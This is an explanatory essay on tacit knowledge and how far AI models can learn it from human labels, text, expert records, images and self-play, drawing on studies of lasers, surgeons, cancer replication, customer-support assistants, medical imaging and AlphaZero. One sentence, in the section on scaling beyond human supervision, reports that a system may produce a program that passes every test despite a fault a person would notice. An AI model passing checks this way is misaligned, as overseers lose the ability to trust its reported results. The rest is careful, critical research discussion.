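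If the mill engineer tells an apprentice "you overtightened the third bolt", she gives him about 30 bits instead of one, and he knows what to change. But advice helps only if the learner can use it. Choshen and colleagues report that BabyLM entries trained with a larger model's feedback did no better than the best entries trained on text alone.

### When every answer passes through a person

More data doesn't help if it always leaves out the same thing. Suppose an inspector at the mill labels each bearing "fine" or "worn", and one in ten of the "fine" bearings will fail within a week. If a model learns only from the labels, and nothing else in its data distinguishes the bad bearings from the good ones, the best it can do is predict that every "fine" bearing will last the week. It will be wrong about a tenth of them, however many labels the inspector provides.

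Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, generalises this argument. Call the truth Y, the human signal S and the trained model M. If the model can learn about the truth only through the signal, then:

information in M about Y ≤ information in S about Y.

The paper concludes that error cannot fall below a certain level, even with a bigger model or more human data. It attributes this minimum to random mistakes, biased preferences and details that people's labels or words leave out. An outside source of information, such as running a program to see whether it works, can lower or remove this minimum.

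The inequality is standard and correct, but the proof of an error floor assumes most of what it is meant to show. It assumes, among other things, that the model that best fits the human signal will do worse on the real task than the best possible model. Random mistakes do not necessarily create a floor either. If an inspector mislabels one bearing in five at random, a model with enough similar examples can work out the right label from the majority. Mistakes that inspectors all make in the same direction do not cancel out.

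The paper's experiments add little support. In one, models learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers and then predicted further preferences. Their accuracy was between 35% and 47%, below the 50% that guessing would give, so small improvements from adding another model's scores mean very little. In another, the system had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. It chose correctly 70% of the time using the signal that stood for human judgement and 100% of the time using the outside signal, but the outside signal was only whether the solution matched the answer key.

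The slowness of human teaching matters most where people are the only source of information about what is right. Developers already avoid relying on people in this way in mathematics and programming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a series of methods that depend less and less on people, from human judgement of every answer to systems that find their own problems to practise on. According to the paper, each step away from human judgement brings a new source of error. For example, a program might pass every test despite a fault that a person would have noticed.

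The mill could also leave each bearing running for the week instead of asking for the inspector's opinion, but that yields at most one bit per bearing.

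## How much working knowledge is written down

A machine can learn about papermaking from text only if people have written down the relevant knowledge, either explicitly or in a form that lets a reader work it out. Nobody has measured what share of working knowledge is written down in either way. No known measurement supports the claim, often made by writers on management, that 80 or 90% of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how many decisions surgeons leave out when they explain an operation.

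### Where the 80% figure comes from

Writers give different figures for how much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. *The third place of knowledge management*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, repeats a figure of 95%. The columnist admits to having "no idea" how anyone calculated it, but thinks it will seem right to anyone who has worked as a consultant.

*The Information Challenge* (Joining Dots, 2005) cites a similar figure from a 2002 paper by the research company Gartner, which said that more than 80% of companies' digital information sat on individual hard drives and in personal files. People had already written this information down, but kept it where colleagues couldn't find it. Someone could easily misremember the figure as 80% being in people's heads, though there is no evidence that the claim about people's heads began that way.

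There is also an opposite claim, that 90% of corporate memory exists on paper. Mancini (2010), in *Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?*, admits to having often cited a 1998 study by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand for this figure, and wonders whether it is a legend. If "corporate memory" means everything a company knows, this claim and the claim that 95% of it is tacit cannot both be true.

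Robert Kelley, who wrote *How to Be a Star at Work*, asked workers what percentage of the knowledge they needed for their job they kept in their own minds. According to *Conversations and collaboration*, the average answer was about 75% in 1986 and 15 to 20 points lower by the late 1990s, and at one company it was as low as 10%. Kelley collected some of these answers by asking for a show of hands at seminars. His question also doesn't measure how much knowledge is unwritten, because knowledge can be in someone's head and in a book at the same time. For example, surgeons remember a great deal of anatomy that is nearly all in textbooks.

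Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* uses indirect evidence from a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work, such as vocational training and wage subsidies. The results varied widely, and recorded factors such as a programme's length, its mentoring and the state of the economy explained only about 30% of the variation. The article suggests that the other 70% may partly reflect the unwritten skill of the people who ran the programmes, though it says measurement error or missing variables may be the cause. Some of it would also be chance, since two trials of an identical programme rarely give identical results, so the 70% is not an estimate of how much knowledge is tacit.

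### What a real measurement would need

The percentage of working knowledge that is written down is hard to measure because knowledge doesn't come in obvious units. The mill engineer knows that a certain pump sticks in damp weather, which seems to be one fact. She also knows how a roller sounds a week before it fails, which could count as one fact or as thousands, one for each combination of speed, load and noise. Counting steps can also mislead, since a manual that gives 99 of the 100 steps in a job may be useless if the missing step is the one that keeps the machine from jamming.

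It would be more practical to count tasks. Researchers could draw a random sample from all paid work, weighting each kind of task by the hours people spend on it. Otherwise the answer would depend on which tasks they picked, because much more of the necessary knowledge is written down for filling in a tax return than for tuning a paper machine.

Researchers would then need to test whether the written material is sufficient. They could give it to people who had never done the task, forbid them to ask anyone for help, and count how many did the job to a professional standard. The result would depend on whether they tested school leavers, engineers or language models, so they would have to specify which. Nobody has done this for a representative sample of work, though Collins came close for one device.

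### Building a laser from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build the laser reached Britain.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

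Secrecy was one reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another claimed to have told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

The builders left out other details because they did not know that these mattered. The laser needs a very fast pulse of current, and a long wire slows the pulse down. Collins told Physics Today that anyone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge, close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart they should be, so someone working from one would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the wire would be too long.

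Builders also received advice that was too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on the electrodes by talking to each other.

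This study covers one type of laser in its first 18 months, when the published articles served mainly to establish who had built it first. Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field was unusually well suited to his argument. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. One British group built what looked like an exact replica of a working laser, but could not get the copy to work and gave up.

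Much of the missing knowledge was what Collins later called relational. Anyone who knew that it mattered could have written "Keep the capacitor close to the electrode." Collins reached a similar view in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), about a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Other scientists took some 20 years to repeat the measurement, and Collins suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make such work easier to reproduce.

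### What surgeons leave out

Experts also omit things when they are trying to be thorough. Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues studied this with cognitive task analysis, in which an analyst uses structured interviews to ask an expert about each step and decision in a task.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and describe everything. The interviews afterwards produced a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard it is safe to push. The researchers then checked what each surgeon had said on film:

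| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps with an explanation of how to do them | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions mentioned | 43% | 25% | 38% |

The surgeons therefore left out between 57% and 75% of the decisions. The more widely quoted figure of nearly 70% comes from *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012). The researchers asked trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carried blood past an injury to the main artery of the thigh. The figure covers only four surgeons, who spoke from memory. Five others gave more complete accounts of the steps because they had instruments and visual aids in front of them. The researchers interviewed a tenth surgeon using cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh approved the resulting description.

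A third study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), filmed three experts teaching how to open an emergency airway through the front of the neck. The experts omitted 73% of the decisions on average, though the list had only five. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

The three results are similar, but they come from ten surgeons and three procedures, which is too few for a general figure about experts. The lists of decisions came from interviews with surgeons, so every item is something a surgeon could say when asked, and the results don't show that 70% of surgical decisions are impossible to put into words. In the airway study, questioning raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%. But anything that no surgeon could explain would be missing from the lists, so the studies don't measure how much of that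 there is.

Sullivan and colleagues estimate that the colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours. For 42 steps and decisions, that is about 11 per eight-hour day, compared with the two to five rules a day that Jackson reported for expert systems. The hospital only had to do the analysis once and could then give the document to every trainee.

### Missing details in cancer research

Scientists are supposed to describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tested whether they do, on a larger scale than Collins could. The team selected 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, and tried to write a full protocol for each from the paper and its supplements.

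As Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report, they could not do this for a single experiment without asking the original researchers for clarification. The amount of help they needed varied:

| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
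| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

For one experiment that needed few clarifications, the paper left out details such as catalogue numbers and how densely the cells were growing at a certain stage. For another that needed extreme clarification, the paper left out the number of cells to inject into each mouse and exactly when to take the measurements.

The result of 0 out of 193 reflects a strict test and doesn't mean the papers were useless. The team wanted to repeat the original experiments closely, so one missing catalogue number was enough for an experiment to fail the test. A biologist who only wanted to use the same technique could fill many gaps with standard laboratory practice, as the team sometimes did. Many of the papers might have scored well if the researchers had counted details instead of whole experiments.

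When asked for help, the original scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no useful help or did not reply. Outside experts reviewed the completed protocols, but 67% of those that reached the laboratory still needed changes. The team eventually repeated 50 experiments. Some of the missing information was presumably in somebody's notebook, but the team discovered some of it only by trying the experiments.

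### Fogbank

Organisations can lose knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States used in some of its nuclear weapons. Its factories made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled most of the equipment. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, began a programme to renew the ageing W76 warhead and needed to make Fogbank again.

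According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76 warhead. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The agency spent $69 million on the consequences, about a third of it to fix the production problems and the rest to develop a substitute and keep the assembly plant ready.

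The agency disputed part of this account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having forgotten the recipe. It said it had needed to rebuild a complex production line from nothing, and that losing experienced staff had made this harder. It had been making the material successfully since 2008.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to, since both mention the departure of the people who knew the work. The auditors also blamed bad management for much of the delay. An argument over safety rules made the new factory open about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process, and the agency made too little use of a small pilot plant. The missing records therefore explain only part of the $69 million. In 2000 the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so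 before, which is a common mistake when only a few employees hold the knowledge.

### What nobody bothers to mention

People also write about unusual events and leave out things that everyone knows. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this *reporting bias*. They found that a huge collection of web text mentioned murdering several times as often as blinking, so a program that estimated how common things are by counting mentions would rank murder as more common than blinking.

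A language model can often do better than that. Medical texts give a blink rate of about 15 times a minute, and one such statement is better evidence than any number of murder reports. The bias does more harm where nobody has stated the true rate. Suppose the mill's repair log has 30 notes from one year about the pump sticking, all on damp days. If the year had 35 damp days, the pump nearly always sticks in damp weather, but if it had 300, the pump sticks on only one damp day in ten. The log doesn't show which is true, because nobody writes a repair note when the pump works.

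Photo captions have similar gaps. Someone who posts a picture of a crowd at a stadium will probably mention the game, not the number of people or who is standing behind whom. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Amita Kamath and colleagues studied how such omissions affect models that process both images and text. They found that the training data had too few examples of counting, spatial position, order in time and things absent from a scene, and that the models did badly on all four. Larger models and more data of the same kind did not fix this, but descriptions that people wrote specifically to include such details did help.

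The study covered OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, which date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The finding about data is likely to hold for longer, because collecting more of people's captions will add few examples of what they habitually leave out.

### Unrecorded, private and scattered knowledge

A model may lack a piece of knowledge because nobody recorded it, because the record is private, or because the relevant facts are scattered across many public texts and no single text combines them. People often say "it isn't written down" in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

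If nobody has recorded something, buying more documents won't help. Someone has to interview the people who know it, record them at work or rediscover it by experiment. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that scientists seldom publish their failures, so colleagues have to ask around to learn what has already been tried. When a technician retires, some of that knowledge is lost. They suggest using AI to collect failures from electronic laboratory notebooks and draft guides to the common ones. This would work for failures that someone had noted, but not for the passing local circumstances that interested Hayek.

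Private records need permission or payment, and so do most scientific publications. About 35% of the roughly 170 million publications in the Dimensions database, or 60 million, are free for anyone to read. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that publishers' known agreements with AI companies raise the share available for training to just under half, not counting unauthorised copies online. The rest is also written down, but there are legal and commercial obstacles to using it.

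A reader who can connect scattered pieces of written knowledge can learn from them without interviewing anyone or getting permission. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help. A small trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

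Language models can sometimes make such connections during training. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on statements giving the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which appeared only as a code number. Three such distances are usually enough to locate a city. After training, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without the distances in its prompt. The researchers found this ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn more complicated patterns.

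## Whether records of expert behaviour contain what experts cannot explain

The mill engineer can hear that a roller's bearing will fail within a week, but she can't describe the sound well enough for anyone else to recognise it. When she hears it, she replaces the bearing. If the mill recorded the sound of every roller and noted which bearings she replaced, a machine might learn to make the same choices without any explanation from her.

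Suppose she replaces one bearing in ten. A network that has learned only this rate can do no better than give every bearing a 10% chance of replacement. To improve, it has to find something in the recordings that correlates with her decisions. If she listens for a faint rattle, detecting the rattle will improve the network's predictions, so training shifts its weights towards detecting it. The network may instead use another feature of the sound that always accompanies the rattle. Either way, its weights hold part of what she knows. Like the network that learned from the inspector's labels, it will repeat her regular mistakes unless the mill gives it a record of which bearings failed.

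### When the record is not enough

Some of what she relies on may be missing from the record. Sound recordings, for example, don't capture the heat of the casing, which she may check by touch.

There may also be too few cases. Suppose the mill has recordings of ten bearings that she replaced and ten that she left. An irrelevant feature that is present in half of all recordings has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching all 20 decisions. A network that can respond to ten million such features would find about ten that match perfectly. With 40 recordings, it would probably find none.

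More recordings do not remove a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. If most of the worn bearings are on the oldest machine, a network could do well by recognising that machine's hum, but it would then fail when the mill replaced the machine.

### Learning from 320 tutoring exchanges

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could work out experts' methods from examples and put them into words. The examples were exchanges from primary-school mathematics tutoring that ended with a pupil's mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. In one problem, Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil answered that 10 were left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point.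 The expert also praised it, but then suggested drawing the 4 cookies and erasing the 3 Mike ate.

The researchers gave 320 of these exchanges to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It wrote out eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Explain the concept.
4. Ask questions that lead the pupil to the answer.
5. Give an example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
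7. Check that the pupil has understood.
8. End with praise.

An earlier team had obtained the experts' own account by interviewing four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, the method that Clark and colleagues used with surgeons. The account has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind that strategy.

GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes, with each account in turn and with no guidance. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Compared with no guidance, the experts' account raised the average of these scores by 0.470 points and the model's account raised it by 0.716.

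The second test used people who had never tutored mathematics. Each of them studied one account, or none, and replied to five mistakes. There were between 85 and 99 people in each group. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes, averaged over usefulness and caring:

| Guidance | Gap to the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
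| Experts' three steps | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the exchanges | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from the exchanges but limited to three | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, written from the exchanges | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

The novices with the eight steps scored slightly higher than the experts, but the interval is too wide to show that the two groups were equally good. The evidence that the eight steps worked better than the experts' three is stronger, because chance alone would produce the 0.517-point difference less than once in a hundred such experiments.

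### Praise and usefulness

Most of that difference was in caring. Novices with the eight steps came 0.818 points closer to the experts on caring than novices with the experts' account. The difference on usefulness was only about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The difference on caring was probably larger because two of the eight steps tell the tutor to be encouraging, whereas the experts' account mentions encouragement only among long lists of options.

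"Praise the effort first" is easy to say, and advice pages for tutors include it. GPT-4o's replies scored higher for caring when it used general tips from a Georgia college's training page than when it used the eight steps. The four tutors could surely have mentioned praising effort first if someone had asked them how to begin a reply. This advice looks more like what surgeons leave out than like knowledge nobody can express, so the result supports Polanyi's paradox less strongly than Cho and colleagues suggest.

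The eight steps produced more useful replies than two sets of general tips, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, which is a better sign that GPT-4o had learned something about teaching mathematics. But some of this advantage may have come from what GPT-4o already knew. The steps it wrote without the exchanges improved its replies by 0.432 points, so the exchanges added only 0.284 of the total improvement of 0.716. The exchanges made a larger difference to the novices, as the table shows.

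From only one to three exchanges, GPT-4o wrote accounts that led to unreliable replies. Quality rose with more exchanges and then levelled off. Cho and colleagues infer that the model learned how experts decide, not just their style. However, learning a style can also take several examples.

The scores are open to doubt because GPT-4o gave nearly all of them. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o scored the experts' replies only 0.04 points higher than the ones it had written with no guidance. Either it was already about as good as the experts at this task, or its scores did not reflect some of what made the experts' replies better. The study did not test whether pupils learned more from any of the replies.

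When the researchers repeated the first test with two Claude models from late 2025, the steps written from the exchanges again worked better than the experts' account. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from early 2024, the experts' account worked better. A model therefore needs to be fairly capable to extract a method from examples, and current models are more capable than any of these.

The method still needed the experts' time, because they wrote their replies specially for the dataset. But replying to a pupil is quicker than explaining how to reply, and many organisations already have records of their experts at work.

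### Customer support

One such record is the chat history of a company that sells software to small American businesses. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 of its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some agents an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats. Its developers had trained it on past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. They had given extra weight to chats by the best agents.

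The best agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, which saved them from solving the wrong problem. Managers often failed to pass this on. In weekly coaching sessions, they might tell an agent to finish chats faster without explaining how. The assistant could suggest a question while the agent was talking to a customer.

With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. Less skilled agents solved 30% more, and the least skilled fifth 36% more. New agents who had the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled agents gained almost nothing, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

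One would expect this pattern if the assistant was spreading the best agents' habits, since those agents already had them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the wording of chats by the most and least skilled agents, using a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity rose from 0.55 among agents without the assistant to 0.61 among those with it, mainly because the less skilled agents changed how they wrote. The researchers call this only suggestive, because a change in customers' questions could also change the wording.

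When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that some agents had learned skills from the assistant that they could use without it.

Part of the gain might have come from the assistant's links to the company's technical documents, which contain explicit knowledge, and from its improvements to agents' English. Managers also chose which agents got the assistant first, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. A more direct test would compare it with an assistant trained only on average agents' chats.

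The gains also depended on how many examples the assistant had learned from. It shortened chats by roughly 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. Agents already knew how to deal with common problems, while the assistant had few examples of the rarest and made no suggestion when it had too few.

The best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more often, even though this did not improve their work. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from their chats.

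### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 5,940 recently hired agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who handled 2.56 million chats about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

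Agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These averages include all chats, though agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of them. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. The researchers point out that agents still had to follow company rules, so the assistant could not offer customers a better refund.

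As in the earlier study, the weakest agents gained most. The assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.812 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.283 among the highest-rated fifth. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often when those agents used the assistant. Ni and colleagues found that these agents then spent longer in other chats and so replied more slowly.

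The estimates for the two extremes are probably too large. Some agents are in the bottom fifth because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings would have risen anyway. Average ratings among the lowest-rated agents with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the assistant's estimated effect includes the whole increase. Similarly, some of the decline at the top may be because agents there had had a lucky month.

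The trial supports the finding that such assistants help weaker agents most, but it gives less support to the claim that they pass on the best agents' tacit knowledge. Ni and colleagues say that the developers trained the assistant on service chats and order details, and do not mention any extra weight on data from the best agents. An assistant that had learned only the usual diagnosis for each complaint might also have helped beginners.

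### Sex from a retina, race from an X-ray

In both customer-support studies, the models learned from people who could already do the job. Models trained on medical images have also found patterns that no expert had taught them. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.97, which means it would give a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

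The photographs came with a record of each patient's sex, so the network could learn without an eye doctor's judgement. It found information in the images that experts did not know how to use, so it was not recovering their tacit knowledge.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues replicated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). A later review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, reports that their model was right for 86.5% of photographs from the collection it was trained on and 78.6% of those from elsewhere. The signal was therefore real, but some of the accuracy depended on the collection.

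People have since put part of the pattern into words, using features that doctors can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes research in which women's retinas tended to look greener and bluer, with a more oval optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one artery closer to the centre of vision. A simple formula based on such features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. The networks do better, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* says the features behind their predictions remain elusive.

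In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, although radiologists generally believed that nobody could. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals whose images they had not been trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the networks did this, but could not identify a feature that explained the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The networks still worked without information about bone density, and in most cases they needed only a ninth of the image.

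A network may reach such accuracy through a shortcut, without learning anything about the body. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that appeared to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise where the X-ray came from. Suppose that 40% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 5% at another, and that each hospital supplies the same number of X-rays. A model that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from a mark in the corner of the image, would have an AUC of 0.75 across the two hospitals but would do no better than guessing within either one.

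Testing a model at a new hospital exposes a shortcut of this kind, but not one that works at every hospital. If patients of different races tend to differ in other ways, recorded or not, a network may predict race from those differences wherever it is tested. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart remained accurate at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate to begin with, did not carry over well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the groups. This shows why an unexplained pattern needs further testing, though it does not explain the X-ray result, which involved a different kind of image.

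Shortcuts can affect a model's medical judgements too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examined models that detect an enlarged heart from an X-ray. The researchers trained many versions with different amounts of information about race, and found that the amount strongly affected how fairly the models treated Black and White patients. Some versions were fairer and still performed well, so the model had not needed the shortcut. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, found that altering the training images made models fairer and worse at detecting race.

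The mill could run similar checks on a network that had learned from its engineer. It could test the network on a machine not in the training recordings, or play the rattle of a worn bearing over the hum of a newer machine. If the network's answer depended on the hum instead of the rattle, it would not have learned her skill, however well it had predicted her past decisions.

### From AlphaZero to grandmasters

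People can also learn from machines that cannot explain themselves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human ideas in the program's network, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

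They started with positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, and its network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the continuation it chose, z⁺, with those along a continuation it rejected, z⁻. They then searched for a set of weights, v, that gave the chosen continuation at least as high a total at every step:

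v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

Here v · z is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The search favoured sets with few non-zero weights, so that each set would represent a single idea. For some ideas, such as avoiding a danger, the inequality was reversed.

To find the ideas worth teaching, the researchers tried teaching the candidates to an early version of AlphaZero. They kept only those that this version had not already learned and could learn from examples well enough to solve new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns in human games could account for them about as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

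The human pupils were four leading grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Nobody told them what the ideas were. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
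| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. Later it gave up its queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser ones. The sacrifice worked only because of the weakness the pawn move had created.

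All four grandmasters improved, but the study was small. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular ideas, although world-class players already look for moves that are not obvious. Some of the later puzzles may also have been easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped separate these explanations.

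If they did learn the ideas, they learned them much as apprentices learn a craft, by studying a more skilled player's moves. Schut and colleagues tried to put some of the ideas into words, but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. What stronger chess programs have learned may be even harder to describe. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers of its network, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy from the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

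## Whether physical skill can be learned from text, video and demonstrations

The mill engineer can record her decision to replace a bearing in one line of a log, but no log contains the many small changes of grip and pressure involved in tightening a bolt by feel. A robot that knows which bolt to tighten must also be able to carry out the movement, whereas a chess program only has to name its move.

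### What text gives a learner without senses

People write a good deal about what they see, feel and do. To find out how much of this models pick up, Xu, Peng and colleagues (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, 2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had used in two earlier surveys. Seven scales, such as how exciting or how large something is, were not tied to a particular sense. Six measured how much people experience a thing through one of their senses, such as by smelling it, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body.

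The researchers then compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The table shows on how many scales they found no shortfall:

| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The researchers also measured whether models and people treated the same words as similar. The correlation between models and people was lower for movement than for the scales that weren't about a sense, by about 0.21 in OpenAI's two models and 0.22 in Google's. The gap for the senses was 0.24 in Google's models but only 0.02 in OpenAI's.

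GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and its text-only predecessor, PaLM, the figure was 26%. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement, but a general improvement would not obviously be larger on the visual scales.

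Part of the gap may come from how models use a rating scale. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini extra training on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. Its agreement with people about which words were similar in sense and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Another version, trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses, also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model probably already contained much of this information and learned to express it as ratings, because so few ratings could not have taught it about thousands of smells and gestures.

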